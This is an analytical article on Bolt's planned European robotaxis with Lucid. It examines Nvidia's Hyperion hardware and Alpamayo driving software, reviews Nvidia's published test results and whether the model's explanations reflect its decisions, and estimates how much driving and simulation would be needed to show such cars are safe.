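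BYD, Geely, Hyundai and Kia are also developing vehicles on Hyperion, and the American ride-hailing company Lyft plans to use it as the model for future fleets. Uber and Autobrains are preparing a robotaxi programme in Munich. NVIDIA also names Foxconn, which plans a robotaxi service in Taiwan in 2028, and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. TIER IV (2026), the Japanese company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, is working with the Technical University of Munich to bring Hyperion to Level 4 driving in Germany.

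The companies on Nvidia's lists use its technology in very different ways. The Gravity robotaxi runs Nuro's software on Thor computers, while Tesla appears in the same blog post only because it trains its neural networks on Nvidia machines. TechInsights' *NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Gathers Momentum* (2026) warns that the commercial picture is more nuanced than the partner list suggests. The lists show that many companies are willing to design around Nvidia's hardware, but they are weak evidence that it is ready for driverless service, because most of the programmes are still in development.

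Swapping the software is also harder than the table suggests. A neural network trained with cameras at the height of a van's roof may misjudge distances from the lower roof of a Cosmos. The new supplier would have to adapt its system to Lucid's brakes and steering, and most of the testing would start again. Bolt would still keep the sensors, computers and wiring, so it would not have to rebuild the cars.

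### Dependence on one supplier

Bolt and Lucid would find it difficult to replace Nvidia once the Midsize car's wiring, cooling and sensor mounts are built to fit Hyperion. If Thor chips became scarce or expensive, switching to another company's computer would require a new board, new software and new tests. Nvidia warned in its June announcement that it relies on other companies to manufacture its products, and that "NVIDIA will have no liability for failure to deliver or delay". Companies routinely print such warnings for investors. A supply contract could give Lucid stronger rights, but none covering Bolt's cars is public.

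Bolt's other partnerships may not reduce this dependence much. Pony.ai, which is testing vans with Bolt in Luxembourg, developed its latest driving computer with Hyperion and Thor, according to Nvidia. Stellantis is using Hyperion in its work with Wayve and Uber. Bolt could end up with several car models and several kinds of driving software that all depend on Nvidia's chips.

Faults can spread in the same way. If an update makes Thor drop camera images under some rare combination of heat and load, every car with that update has the fault. If a regulator suspended the cars until Nvidia fixed it, Bolt's whole fleet could be off the road, and perhaps other companies' fleets as well. Operators can limit the damage by updating a few hundred cars first and keeping the old version ready to reinstall. This works for faults that appear quickly, but does little against a flaw in the chip itself or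 a seal that starts to leak after three winters.

Rare faults show up sooner in a large fleet. At 80,000 km a year per car, 25,000 cars drive 2 billion km, so a fault that appears once in 100 million km would turn up about 20 times a year. In a fleet of 500 cars, it would turn up once every two and a half years. Shared hardware gives Bolt earlier warning of problems if Nvidia and its other customers report them promptly, but it also exposes far more cars to each problem until someone fixes it.

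Hardware limits how far software updates can raise a car's level of automation. Nvidia promises that updates can unlock higher levels without new hardware, but its specifications take Hyperion 8 no further than Level 3. If, during a taxi's working life, new driving software needs more computing power than Thor provides, Bolt will have to keep older software in those cars or pay for new computers.

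### What is known about the hardware in Bolt's cars

After Nvidia's October event in Berlin, both Potter and 凤凰网 described the future Lucid cars as built on Hyperion, without the qualifier "expected" used in the September terms.

The companies have not said which version of Hyperion the cars will use. Hyperion 10 is the obvious candidate if Lucid has to settle the design soon, but a later version could arrive before Bolt's cars do. The companies have not disclosed the number of sensors either, so 14 cameras and one or three lidars are only a guide to what Bolt might get. Lucid has not said whether it will change Nvidia's sensor layout. It has reason to, because a tall taxi that picks up passengers at the kerb needs different coverage from a low private car, and extra roof sensors would add cost and drag.

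The sensor layout affects how well the data from Madrid can be used, because images taken from one camera height and angle are less useful for training software that will receive images taken from another. If the layout on the recording cars differs much from that on the finished taxi, Nvidia and Bolt will have to convert some of the data or drive the same streets again.

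## The driving software: Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack

On 21 October 2026, at Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin, Bolt announced that the Alpamayo Stack will drive its European robotaxis. Bolt and Nvidia plan to tune the software for European roads. Lucid's cars are due to receive it first, but 凤凰网 reports that Bolt wants to install it in cars from several manufacturers. Potter adds that the two companies plan to connect the software to Bolt's fleet tools, which could, for instance, send a robotaxi its next pick-up point.

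Bolt and Nvidia announced a partnership in March. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA and Bolt team up for European robotaxis*, Bolt planned to use Nvidia's Alpamayo model to teach cars to drive in European cities, and Nvidia gained access to Bolt's driving data. The October choice is broader because it covers the complete driving software. Neither Potter nor 凤凰网 reports the price, the length of the licence, or whether Bolt may run another supplier's software in the same cars.

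Nvidia uses the name Alpamayo for both a family of models and a self-driving stack. It has published the models since January 2026, under a licence that now lets anyone use them commercially, including Bolt's competitors. In August, a fact sheet for the models, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), still listed "Alpamayo is NVIDIA's self-driving stack" as a common mistake, but two months later Nvidia was offering a self-driving stack under that name. Unlike the free models, the stack should give Bolt a classical driving system to work alongside the model, and Nvidia's help in adapting both to a particular car.

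### A reasoning model and a classical system

Lambert reports that Nvidia describes the stack as "reasoning AI" combined with classical perception and planning. In the classical part, perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planner then generates many possible paths, rejects those that would hit something or break a traffic rule, and picks the best of the rest. After a mistake, engineers can check each step, for example to see whether the perception software missed a cyclist. But each step passes on only the kinds of information its designers chose. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the list may contain only a standing pedestrian and a red light, so the car would wait.

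The reasoning model uses one neural network to turn camera images into a path, without making such a list in between. It learns from recordings of human drivers, so it can pick up responses that nobody wrote down as rules, perhaps including what to do about the police officer. But engineers can't predict what it will do in every scene, and its mistakes are harder to trace.

The two halves also differ in their inputs. The published Alpamayo models use camera video, text and the car's recent motion, but not radar or lidar data. If the model in Bolt's cars has the same inputs, only the classical half will use the lidar and radar. When a low sun dazzles the cameras, the model's path could then become unreliable while the classical half still detects a pedestrian.

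In his keynote at the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a reasoning model and a classical driving system that run side by side, with a separate evaluator that chooses between them. The car follows the reasoning model's path when the evaluator has high confidence that the model can handle the situation safely. Otherwise the classical system drives. Huang was talking about a Mercedes-Benz with a human driver at the wheel. Nvidia does not appear to have explained how the evaluator measures confidence, or whether Bolt's cars will have the same arrangement.

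The evaluator's settings could matter as much as the quality of the reasoning model or the classical planner. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane on a road with a solid centre line. The reasoning model plans a path that crosses the line by 80 centimetres to pass the van, while the classical planner follows the rule and waits. If the evaluator always selects the stricter plan, the taxi waits until the van moves. If it rejects only paths that risk a collision, the taxi passes when the other lane is clear and waits when the lidar detects an oncoming cyclist. The evaluator has to reject enough paths to act as a check on the reasoning model without leaving the car stuck in the unusual situations for which Bolt needs that model.

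The halves could also work in sequence. The newer Alpamayo 2 Super can produce short decisions such as "yield" or "change lanes", and NVIDIA suggests that a classical planner could use them. The classical half would then always plan the final path. This would leave fewer conflicts to settle, but the car would lose some of what the model has learned about carrying out a manoeuvre.

### What Halos OS does

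Halos OS is the safety layer beneath the driving programs. Nvidia named it as part of the software for the robotaxi fleet it announced with Uber in March. According to the August fact sheet, the core of Halos builds on DriveOS, Nvidia's ASIL D-certified operating system for cars, and the Halos application layer supports Alpamayo models. An operating system of this kind reserves memory and processor time for each program, so a crash in one can't stop another. It also checks that results arrive on time.

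Nvidia has published little about what Halos OS does when the reasoning model and the classical half disagree or one of them fails, but the options are fairly clear from the way engineers build such systems. If the reasoning model misses a deadline, the car can follow its last path briefly, then switch to the classical planner. If the classical half fails, the model has no independent check, and a cautious design would end the trip at the next safe place. If both fail, the second computer has to carry out a stop that the car planned earlier. Disagreement is harder to handle because both programs may be running without faults. The operating system can't determine which path is better, so the evaluator has to.

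Carmakers can add their own safety checks. Volvo Cars plans to combine the Alpamayo Stack and Halos OS with its existing safety systems, 凤凰网 reports. NVIDIA described its earlier driving software as modular, so customers could adopt all or part of it. Lucid and Bolt have not said whether they will add their own checks.

### How the first Alpamayo model draws a path

Nvidia's researchers described the first model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), and the company renamed the model Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. The model has three main parts: an encoder that processes the images, a backbone that writes an explanation, and a decoder that generates the path.

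The researchers tested the model with two forward cameras, a wide-angle one with a 120-degree field of view and a telephoto one with 30 degrees. The published version uses four cameras and four images from each. The encoder divides each image into patches and converts them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A 448 by 280 pixel image becomes 160 tokens. At that resolution, a pedestrian 50 metres away is about two pixels across in the wide-angle image and nine in the telephoto image, so the model needs both cameras.

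The backbone, Cosmos-Reason, is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Nvidia trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about physical scenes before adapting it to driving. For each scene, it writes a short explanation that Nvidia calls a Chain of Causation. In one example, the car is moving to the right because construction barriers block part of its lane.

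Nvidia's researchers restricted what these explanations may contain. Each one names at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a fixed list of 15. It may cite only causes that affected the decision and were visible in the two seconds before it. Older collections of explanations often mentioned irrelevant details such as sunny weather, or explained a manoeuvre by something that happened after it. A model trained on such examples learns to write sentences that have little to do with driving.

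The path consists of 64 points at intervals of 0.1 seconds, so it covers the next 6.4 seconds. The decoder doesn't place the points directly. It predicts an acceleration and a curvature for each interval, and simple formulas convert these into motion:

*new speed = old speed + acceleration × 0.1 s*

*new heading = old heading + curvature × distance covered*

A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared slows to 9.8 metres per second after the first 0.1-second interval and covers 0.99 metres. On a curve with a radius of 20 metres, which is a curvature of 0.05 per metre, it also turns by just under 3 degrees. Unlike a freely drawn line, a path built this way can't jump sideways or turn on the spot.

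The decoder finds these 128 numbers (64 accelerations and 64 curvatures) by a method called flow matching. During training, the researchers take the controls *a* from a human drive and mix them with random noise *ε*:

*x = t·a + (1 − t)·ε*

Here *t* runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the human drive. The network learns to estimate the direction *a − ε*, which leads from the noise to the human controls. In the car it starts from fresh noise and takes five or ten small steps in the direction it estimates. Different noise can lead to different sensible paths, such as passing the van or waiting behind it. The decoder bases its estimate on the images and the car's motion as well as the explanation.

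### How Nvidia trained it

The training data came from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, including the US and parts of the EU. The researchers first trained the backbone to predict paths as well as words. To do this, they converted each acceleration and curvature value into a token, so that a path became a sequence of 128 tokens. They trained the faster flow-matching decoder alongside the backbone.

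The researchers then taught the model to explain its decisions, using 700,000 video segments with written explanations. People checked roughly a tenth of these. Other AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote the rest and could see what the car did next. The researchers also had GPT-5 grade a sample of the explanations through true-or-false questions, and its grades agreed with human grades 92% of the time.

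The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. For each scene, Alpamayo generates a group of explanations and paths, and each receives a reward *r*. Its advantage is *r* minus the group's average, so an answer counts as good only in comparison with the others. The reward has three parts:

- A large reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation.
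- A simple program checks whether the path carries out the manoeuvre that the explanation describes, and gives 1 or 0.
- A score for the path itself penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from what the human driver did.

### What the 2025 experiments found

The researchers compared the model with a baseline trained on the same scenes to produce paths without explanations. In the first two rows of the table, each model predicted six paths for a recorded scene, and the error is the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. This measure is generous because a moving car must choose one path without knowing which is best. The first two rows come from a small version of the model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The other rows come from AlpaSim, Nvidia's simulator, in which the model controls the car.

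| Test | Paths only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, ordinary scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Path error, challenging scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulated scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulated scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| Same, without close encounters that were not the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

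Explanations reduced the error by about an eighth in challenging scenes and a twentieth in ordinary ones, which supports Nvidia's argument that reasoning helps most when driving is difficult. But a version trained only to label its manoeuvres, with terms such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", achieved about half as much improvement in the challenging scenes.

The simulator results are weaker evidence. They cover 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 25 minutes of driving, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The model with explanations stayed on the road more often. Its rate of close encounters was 3% instead of 4%, but that is a difference of less than one scene in 75, and the last row shows almost no difference. Nvidia's fact sheet makes the result look stronger by reporting 35% fewer close encounters. In the original paper, 35% is the reduction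 in cars leaving the road, and the reduction in close encounters is 25%.

The researchers tested reinforcement learning separately, again with the small model, and added the rewards one at a time. The path error in this table is larger partly because it is calculated from the single path the model rated most likely.

| Training | Path error | Explanation grade (0–5) | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
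|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for matching the path | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

The safety reward, which directly penalises dangerous paths, reduced close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7% while hardly changing the explanations. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a taxi operator.

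Nvidia also used the model to drive a test car on city streets without human intervention. The test shows that the model can drive a real car, but not how often it fails, because the account of the test gives no distance or number of trips.

### Alpamayo 2 Super

Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Super in May 2026 and published it in August. It has 34 billion parameters, and Nvidia trained it on about 115,000 hours of driving. It can use seven cameras that together cover 360 degrees around the car. It also answers questions about a scene and marks the object in the image that an answer refers to. The table uses Nvidia's own results, and the path errors are again for the best of six attempts.

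| Model | Parameters | Path error, challenging scenes | AlpaSim score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 0.414 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 0.433 |

NVIDIA argues that the larger model generalises better from few examples, which should help in rare situations with several road users. Its own figures give this only modest support. More than tripling the parameters reduced the path error by half a centimetre, and the margins of error on the two AlpaSim scores overlap. The big improvement came between Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which are the same size. Version 1.5 added reinforcement learning and route directions, so better training and inputs probably mattered more than size.

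If the AlpaSim score is still defined as it was in the 2025 paper, Alpamayo 2 Super drives an average of 1.5 km before it leaves the road or comes too close to another road user. A taxi service would be impossible at that rate, but the figure doesn't predict how Bolt's cars will perform, because Nvidia chose difficult scenes, a close encounter is not necessarily a crash, and the model drove without the classical half of the stack.

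Alpamayo 2 Super is also too big to run in the car. With seven cameras it needed about 76 GB of memory in Nvidia's test, and a Thor computer has 64 GB. Nvidia therefore treats it as a teacher for a much smaller model. The teacher processes recordings in a data centre, and developers train the smaller model to reproduce its paths or its internal representations of the scenes, a method known as distillation. The smaller model can learn from far more examples than people could label, but it can also copy the teacher's mistakes.

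### Alpamayo 2 Edge and the time between updates

At the Berlin conference Nvidia also presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, which is small enough to run in a car. 凤凰网 reports that it has 2 billion parameters and that Nvidia designed it to run ten times a second on Thor. It is the obvious candidate for Bolt's cars, though the companies have not said which model they will use.

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres per second, or about 1.4 metres between updates. Over that distance, a separate controller keeps adjusting the steering and brakes to follow the last path, which extends several seconds ahead. The delay matters when something new appears, such as the man who steps out between parked cars in the earlier example. Waiting for the next update and calculating a new path took up to 0.2 seconds there, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres. A missed update adds another 1.4 metres. At 30 km/h,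 the car covers only 0.8 metres between updates. The classical half can shorten the delay if it runs more often and can brake without waiting for the model.

Alpamayo-R1 spends most of its computing time writing explanations. Each update took 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write a 40-token explanation. Without the explanation, it took 29. Nvidia measured this on an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation graphics card, so these times are a poor guide to its speed on Thor.

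Nvidia's Marco Pavone and Boris Ivanovic discuss how to fit reasoning models within a car's limits on computing power and response time in the company's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). A rough calculation shows why this is difficult. To write each token, the computer has to read nearly the whole model from memory. Two billion parameters take up 1 GB if each is compressed to four bits. Assuming the memory supplies 270 GB per second, each token takes 3.7 milliseconds and 40 tokens take about 150, already more than the 100 milliseconds available. Developers can shorten the explanations, write several tokens at once, or update the path more often than the explanation. The last method would leave some paths without a fresh explanation, making accidents harder to investigate.

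The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reports in *英伟达博客发声* that Edge improves closed-loop performance by 48.9%, measured while the model controls a simulated car. This relative gain could be from a low starting level, so Bolt would also need to know how often the model still fails and how much the classical half reduces those failures.

### Whether reasoning helps in rare situations

The best evidence that reasoning helps is that the gain in the 2025 experiments was larger in difficult scenes, with the same training scenes and model size. Explanations may help because they make the network represent the cause of a manoeuvre as well as its path. If human drivers slow down for roadworks on a bend, a model that learns only paths may connect the braking with the bend, while one that also has to name the barriers is more likely to brake for barriers on a straight road. In a similar example from Nvidia's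 researchers, the model overlooked a construction site before reinforcement learning and moved around it afterwards.

A driving model evidently doesn't need a language backbone like Alpamayo's to score well in AlpaSim. In November 2026 KE:SAI, which publishes open driving models, released a camera-only model with 68 million parameters. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim after less than a day of training on eight graphics processors. It has about 150 times fewer parameters than those models, too few to contain a language backbone like theirs.

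This doesn't prove that reasoning is useless. The small model might do even better with explanations, and the comparison leaves out Alpamayo 2 Super. AlpaSim may also contain too few of the situations in which reasoning would matter. The 913 scenes that Nvidia used for Alpamayo 2 Super last roughly 20 seconds each, or about five hours in total, and may not include, for example, a police officer overruling a traffic light.

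On Nvidia's separate test of reasoning about unfamiliar scenes, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, ahead of Nvidia's own Alpamayo 2 Super at 0.433. Alpamayo 2 Super came first of 37 models on LingoQA, a set of questions about more ordinary driving scenes, so specialised training does help with common driving questions. The lower score on unfamiliar scenes is more worrying for Bolt, because Nvidia recommends a reasoning model for those cases. GPT-5.5 isn't a practical alternative, since it is far too large for a car and doesn't generate driving paths in a tenth of a second.

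The results suggest that learning from explanations improves the paths somewhat, especially in difficult scenes. They don't show that the car can reason through situations unlike any in its training data. Bolt will need the classical half to be cautious in those situations, and the car may sometimes have to stop and get advice from a human.

### Whether the explanation reflects what determines the path

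Nvidia promotes the explanations as a way to inspect driving decisions and trace failures, but they may not give the actual reason for a decision. The model writes the explanation before it draws the path, and the decoder uses both the explanation and the images. If the car brakes and the model writes that a pedestrian is crossing, the pedestrian may have caused the braking, but the decoder could also have responded to something in the images that the explanation leaves out.

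Alpamayo-R1's written explanations sometimes did not match the path it produced, so a good explanation does not guarantee good driving. At one stop sign, before reinforcement learning, the model correctly wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never continued. When the researchers rewarded only the quality of its explanations, the explanations improved but matched the path in 53% of cases, down from 62%.

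The reward for matching raised the figure to 85%. After the safety reward it was 83%, so in about one case in six the explanation described a different manoeuvre or was too unclear for the program to check. A match shows only that the manoeuvres agree, not that the stated reason caused the manoeuvre. Suppose a robotaxi slows for a red light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb, and the model writes that it is yielding to the pedestrian. The car does slow along the planned path, so the check gives full marks. If the light was the real cause, the car may not slow for a pedestrian at a crossing with no light. The grade for the explanation doesn't solve this either, because it measures similarity to a reference text that another AI model may have written.

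To find out what determines the path, researchers have to change one thing at a time. They could remove the pedestrian from the images and see whether the car still brakes, or keep the images and replace "yield to the pedestrian" with "continue at the same speed". If the path stays the same after the text changes, the explanation had little influence. The matching scores don't come from tests of this kind. Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 Super can follow written directions, so text can affect their paths, but those directions come from outside, unlike the explanations the models write themselves.

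Bolt can use the explanations to find scenes that need investigation, such as those where the text doesn't match the path. The explanations would be weak evidence after an accident. Investigators would do better to rerun the recorded images through the model with small changes and check what the classical half had detected.

### Nuro's software in Uber's Lucid cars

Lambert points out that Lucid now has two robotaxi customers with different driving software. Nuro, which supplies the software for Uber's Gravity cars, describes a similar pairing of a large learned model with explicit safety checks, so the basic designs may be fairly similar despite the different brand names.

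The two systems differ more in how far along they are. Nuro's software has been driving Lucid cars in Silicon Valley with nobody in the driver's seat since November, while Nvidia's has yet to drive a Lucid robotaxi in Europe, even with a supervisor. Nuro also starts with only one Lucid model. Nvidia wants the same stack to work for Bolt, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and others, which gives it more sources of data but also more combinations of brakes, cameras and roads to test. This breadth helps Bolt if it adds other makes to its fleet, but Nuro's record would matter more if Bolt only wanted driverless Lucids as soon as possible.

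No company appears to be running a driverless passenger service on Alpamayo yet. In August, Nvidia expected the first production cars with small models distilled from Alpamayo around the end of 2026 or early 2027. 凤凰网 reports that Mercedes-Benz expects German approval soon for a city driving system it developed with Nvidia, but the system only assists a human driver. The first large robotaxi test is likely to be in California. Uber and Nvidia plan to start a service that runs entirely on Nvidia's driving software in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027, and to reach 28 cities by 2028. Bolt could then learn from those paid trips while its own cars are still recording streets in Madrid.

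## From driving data to evidence of safety

Bolt's first cars in Madrid, due in 2027, will record real driving data and won't carry passengers at first. Bolt and Nvidia want to use the data to develop the software and to validate it, which means gathering evidence that it drives safely enough. Lambert reports that even the recording still needs regulators' approval.

Some Spanish coverage gave a different impression. The headline of El Español's *Bolt entra en la guerra del taxi autónomo en Madrid* (2026) reports that Bolt is teaming up with Nvidia and Lucid to open its service in 2027. Economía Digital's *Bolt entra en la batalla de los robotaxis en Madrid con Nvidia* (2026) reports more cautiously that Bolt's *programme* will start in Madrid that year. The cautious version is consistent with the companies' own account. Kay Stepper, the president of Lucid Technologies, counted the "launch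 of data collection next year" among "the first steps" towards autonomous mobility in Europe.

### Bolt's March agreement with Nvidia

The idea of using Bolt's data is older than the Madrid plan. Under the March 2026 partnership, Bolt is to contribute data from its ride-hailing and car-sharing fleets, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Engadget describes three uses for the data. Cosmos, Nvidia's family of models for interpreting and generating video of physical scenes, searches it for useful moments. Omniverse, Nvidia's simulation software, rebuilds recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes, and Cosmos then generates further versions of those scenes.

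Jevgeni Kabanov, who runs Bolt's automated-driving business, called real-world data "the most valuable asset in the race for safe autonomy" in EV Magazine's *Bolt and NVIDIA*. But much of the data a ride-hailing company normally holds is unsuitable for training a driving model. A driver's phone records where the car went and how hard it braked, but not what made the driver brake, such as a dog running into the road. To capture that, Nvidia needs synchronised cameras, radar and lidar, preferably mounted as they will be on the taxi.

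Bolt's trip records are more useful for deciding where and when to record, since few companies know as well as Bolt does where and when people take these trips. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) explains that test data has to match the driving that customers will do, so a collection with too many motorway kilometres can't support a claim about city junctions. If a tenth of Bolt's trips in Madrid start after midnight, about a tenth of the recordings should too.

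Kabanov also promised that Europe would keep "full control over our data and technology", while Engadget reports that Nvidia gains access to the data. The promise and the report are compatible if the contract limits what Nvidia may do with the data. If Nvidia can use the Madrid recordings to improve the software it supplies to Uber's European projects, Bolt will be paying to help a competitor. heise's *Bolt relies on Nvidia technology for robotaxis* found the March agreement vague, with no concrete steps or timeline. Bolt did promise to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and to publish some of its tools as open source.

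### Why record in Europe at all

Nvidia trained its Alpamayo models on driving from 25 countries, so the software won't be new to European streets. But a model trained mostly on American roads may behave in ways that are wrong in Madrid. Most of the US lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but in Spain that is an offence unless a separate arrow allows it. A flashing amber light at a Spanish junction often lets a car turn but requires it to give way to people on the crossing. On a Spanish roundabout, drivers have to exit from the outer lane, and many don't, so the car must follow the rule and anticipate how other drivers break it.

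Driving also varies a great deal within Europe. Brussels and Paris let cyclists ride against the traffic on many one-way streets. In Germany, when passengers step out of a stopped tram into the road, drivers passing it have to slow to walking pace and wait if necessary. When two cars meet on a narrow street in an old town, the drivers have to settle who reverses, usually with a wave or a flash of the headlights.

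Language matters because a small panel can change the meaning of the sign above it. "Anlieger frei" under a German no-entry sign for vehicles admits people with business in the street, so a taxi may enter to collect a resident but not to take a short cut. A model that recognises the sign but can't read the panel will get one of these cases wrong.

In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), Yan Wang and colleagues tested how well programs that find cars in three-dimensional sensor data work outside the places where they were trained. Accuracy fell sharply. The biggest single cause was that American cars are larger than German ones, and a simple correction for average size recovered much of the loss. This is encouraging, because such a gap can be easy to close once engineers know about it. But the study covered only detection, and wrong assumptions about who gives way are harder to correct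 than those about car size.

The British company Wayve said in 2025 that after about 500 hours of driving in the US, its complete driving model, first trained in Britain, performed about as well there as in Britain. If Nvidia's software adapts as easily, driving in Madrid could supply enough training data within weeks, but proving that the resulting system is safe takes far more driving.

### One cyclist, from recording to release

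Suppose one of the Madrid cars meets a food courier riding an electric bike the wrong way down a one-way street while a van is unloading on the right. The human driver stops, lets the courier squeeze through and drives on. The encounter lasts eight seconds. Bolt and Nvidia have not published a procedure for Madrid, so the steps below are the usual ones in the industry and show where Nvidia's tools would be used.

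The car first has to record the scene with all its sensors synchronized to a common clock. If each of 14 cameras produces 10 megabits of compressed video per second, an hour of driving produces 63 GB of video, not counting lidar or radar data. A hundred cars recording ten hours a day would produce about 23 million GB of video in a year. The cameras also capture faces and number plates, which the companies may have to blur. Blurring faces can hide the direction of a person's gaze, which is a clue to whether they have noticed the car.

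Most of those hours show nothing unusual, so engineers next have to find the few seconds that do. Hard braking is one simple signal. The driving software can also run in the background without controlling the car, while the recorder marks places where the software's path differs from the human driver's. Nvidia's Cosmos Dataset Search finds clips by their content. A neural network converts each clip into a long list of numbers, so that clips of similar situations get similar lists. An engineer who has found one clip of a wrong-way courier can then retrieve the clips with the closest lists, even if nobody has tagged them.

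Next, software or a person labels the position of the courier, the van and the lane in every frame. 凤凰网 reports that Foundation4D, one of the tools Nvidia presented in October, labels video from several cameras without needing lidar. Alpamayo also learns from written explanations, so the clip needs one, such as "stop for the oncoming cyclist because the van blocks the space to the right". Other AI models write most of these explanations, which makes it important to check them. AlpaJudge grades the reasoning in each one and filters out the poor ones.

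Automatic labels contain mistakes, and Topan and colleagues insist that developers measure how many. Precision is the share of objects marked by the labelling tool that are really there, and recall is the share of real objects that the tool marks. Low recall is more dangerous than low precision. If the tool misses couriers carrying large square bags, and the driving model misses them too, a test that compares the two will show no error.

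The developers then train the model further on the new clips, mixed with older ones so that it keeps its existing abilities. NVIDIA lets customers do this with its published models and their own fleet data. Some of the courier clips have to stay out of the training set, because a model tested on scenes it was trained on will look better than it is.

The encounter with the courier can be replayed in simulation. In an open-loop replay, the software receives the recording and calculates what it would do, but the scene doesn't respond. This takes little computing power and can show whether the car brakes for no reason, but not what happens if the software chooses to keep moving. That requires a closed-loop simulation, in which each action changes the next images. Nvidia's NuRec reconstructs the street from the recording and renders it from positions the real car never occupied. Engineers can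 then make the courier faster, have him emerge from behind the van half a second later, or have the car arrive at 40 km/h instead of 25. Cosmos Transfer adds rain or darkness, and a new variant of the Cosmos 3 Nano model generates matching camera and lidar data. According to Nvidia, these methods turn thousands of real cases into millions of combinations.

Automatic analysers search the results for collisions and near misses. Developers set them to flag too many events rather than too few, because missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm. People then review the flagged events. A version that passes goes to a test track and then to public roads with a safety driver, who can correct faults that the simulator did not reproduce. It can then go to a few cars, and later to the rest of the fleet.

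The Alpamayo Agentic Factory, planned for early 2027, is meant to use AI agents to connect data preparation, further training and simulated evaluation, so that developers spend less effort joining the tools together. It could be ready at about the time the Madrid recordings begin. Porsche is leading a similar effort within the Volkswagen group. Nvidia estimates that this process, which is still in development, could remove up to 90% of repeated road tests and shorten development by up to 85%. A faster process also passes mistakes between tools more quickly, and Topan and colleagues include errors that build up across many automated tools among the problems a developer has to control.

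### Why road driving alone can't prove safety

Suppose that Bolt's cars drive *n* kilometres without a fatal crash. Their true rate of fatal crashes could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If such crashes happen independently at an average rate of *r* per kilometre, the probability of having none in *n* kilometres is

*P(no event) = e^(−r·n)*

Setting this to 5% gives *r·n* = 3.0, so

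*r = 3/n*

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more than one death in a given distance, an operator needs to drive three times that distance without a death.

Great Britain had about 5 road deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2023, according to official figures, or one per 320 million km. The number of recording cars in Madrid is not public, so this example assumes a fleet of 100, each driving 200 km a day, or 7.3 million km a year in total. To show that it matches the British rate, the fleet would have to drive 960 million km without a death, which would take about 130 years.

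A year without a death would be weak evidence of safety, because it would only rule out rates above one death per 2.4 million km, about 130 times the British figure. Cars with ten times the British death rate would still have an 80% chance of going the year without a death.

The table repeats the calculation for other events and for the full fleet of 25,000 cars. The two death rates come from official statistics, and the other two are assumptions.

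| Event | Human rate | Distance needed without one | 100 cars | 25,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Great Britain | 1 per 320 million km | 960 million km | 130 years | 6 months |
| Death, US | 1 per 128 million km | 380 million km | 52 years | 11 weeks |
| Serious injury | 1 per 20 million km | 60 million km | 8 years | 12 days |
| Collision with damage | 1 per 500,000 km | 1.5 million km | 11 weeks | 7 hours |

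The full fleet of 25,000 cars could produce the evidence in half a year, but it would be carrying passengers throughout that time without having been proven safe. A small fleet can provide a good deal of data on minor collisions, but this is useful evidence about deaths only if minor and fatal collisions have similar causes. A car that rarely scrapes a bumper might still fail to detect a person lying in the road.

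Real programmes face a harder task than the table suggests. A single death would raise the British requirement from 960 million to about 1.5 billion km. National averages include drunk drivers and motorways, so they are a poor standard for a robotaxi on city streets. Topan and colleagues say that developers often aim to be ten times as safe as human drivers, and put that target at one death in 10 million to 100 million hours. At 20 km/h that is 200 million to 2 billion km, and the operator would need to drive three times that distance. Each software update also changes the driving system, so kilometres driven with an older version count for less.

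### How simulation adds evidence

Simulation lets developers estimate how often the car handles a dangerous situation badly separately from how often that situation arises. Suppose the Madrid recordings contain one wrong-way cyclist per 10,000 km, which is often enough to measure by road driving. The developers then simulate a million realistic variants of the encounter, and the car hits nobody. By the same rule, its chance of hitting the cyclist is below 3 in a million per encounter. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one such collision per 3.3 billion km, a distance the 100 cars would need more than 450 years to drive.

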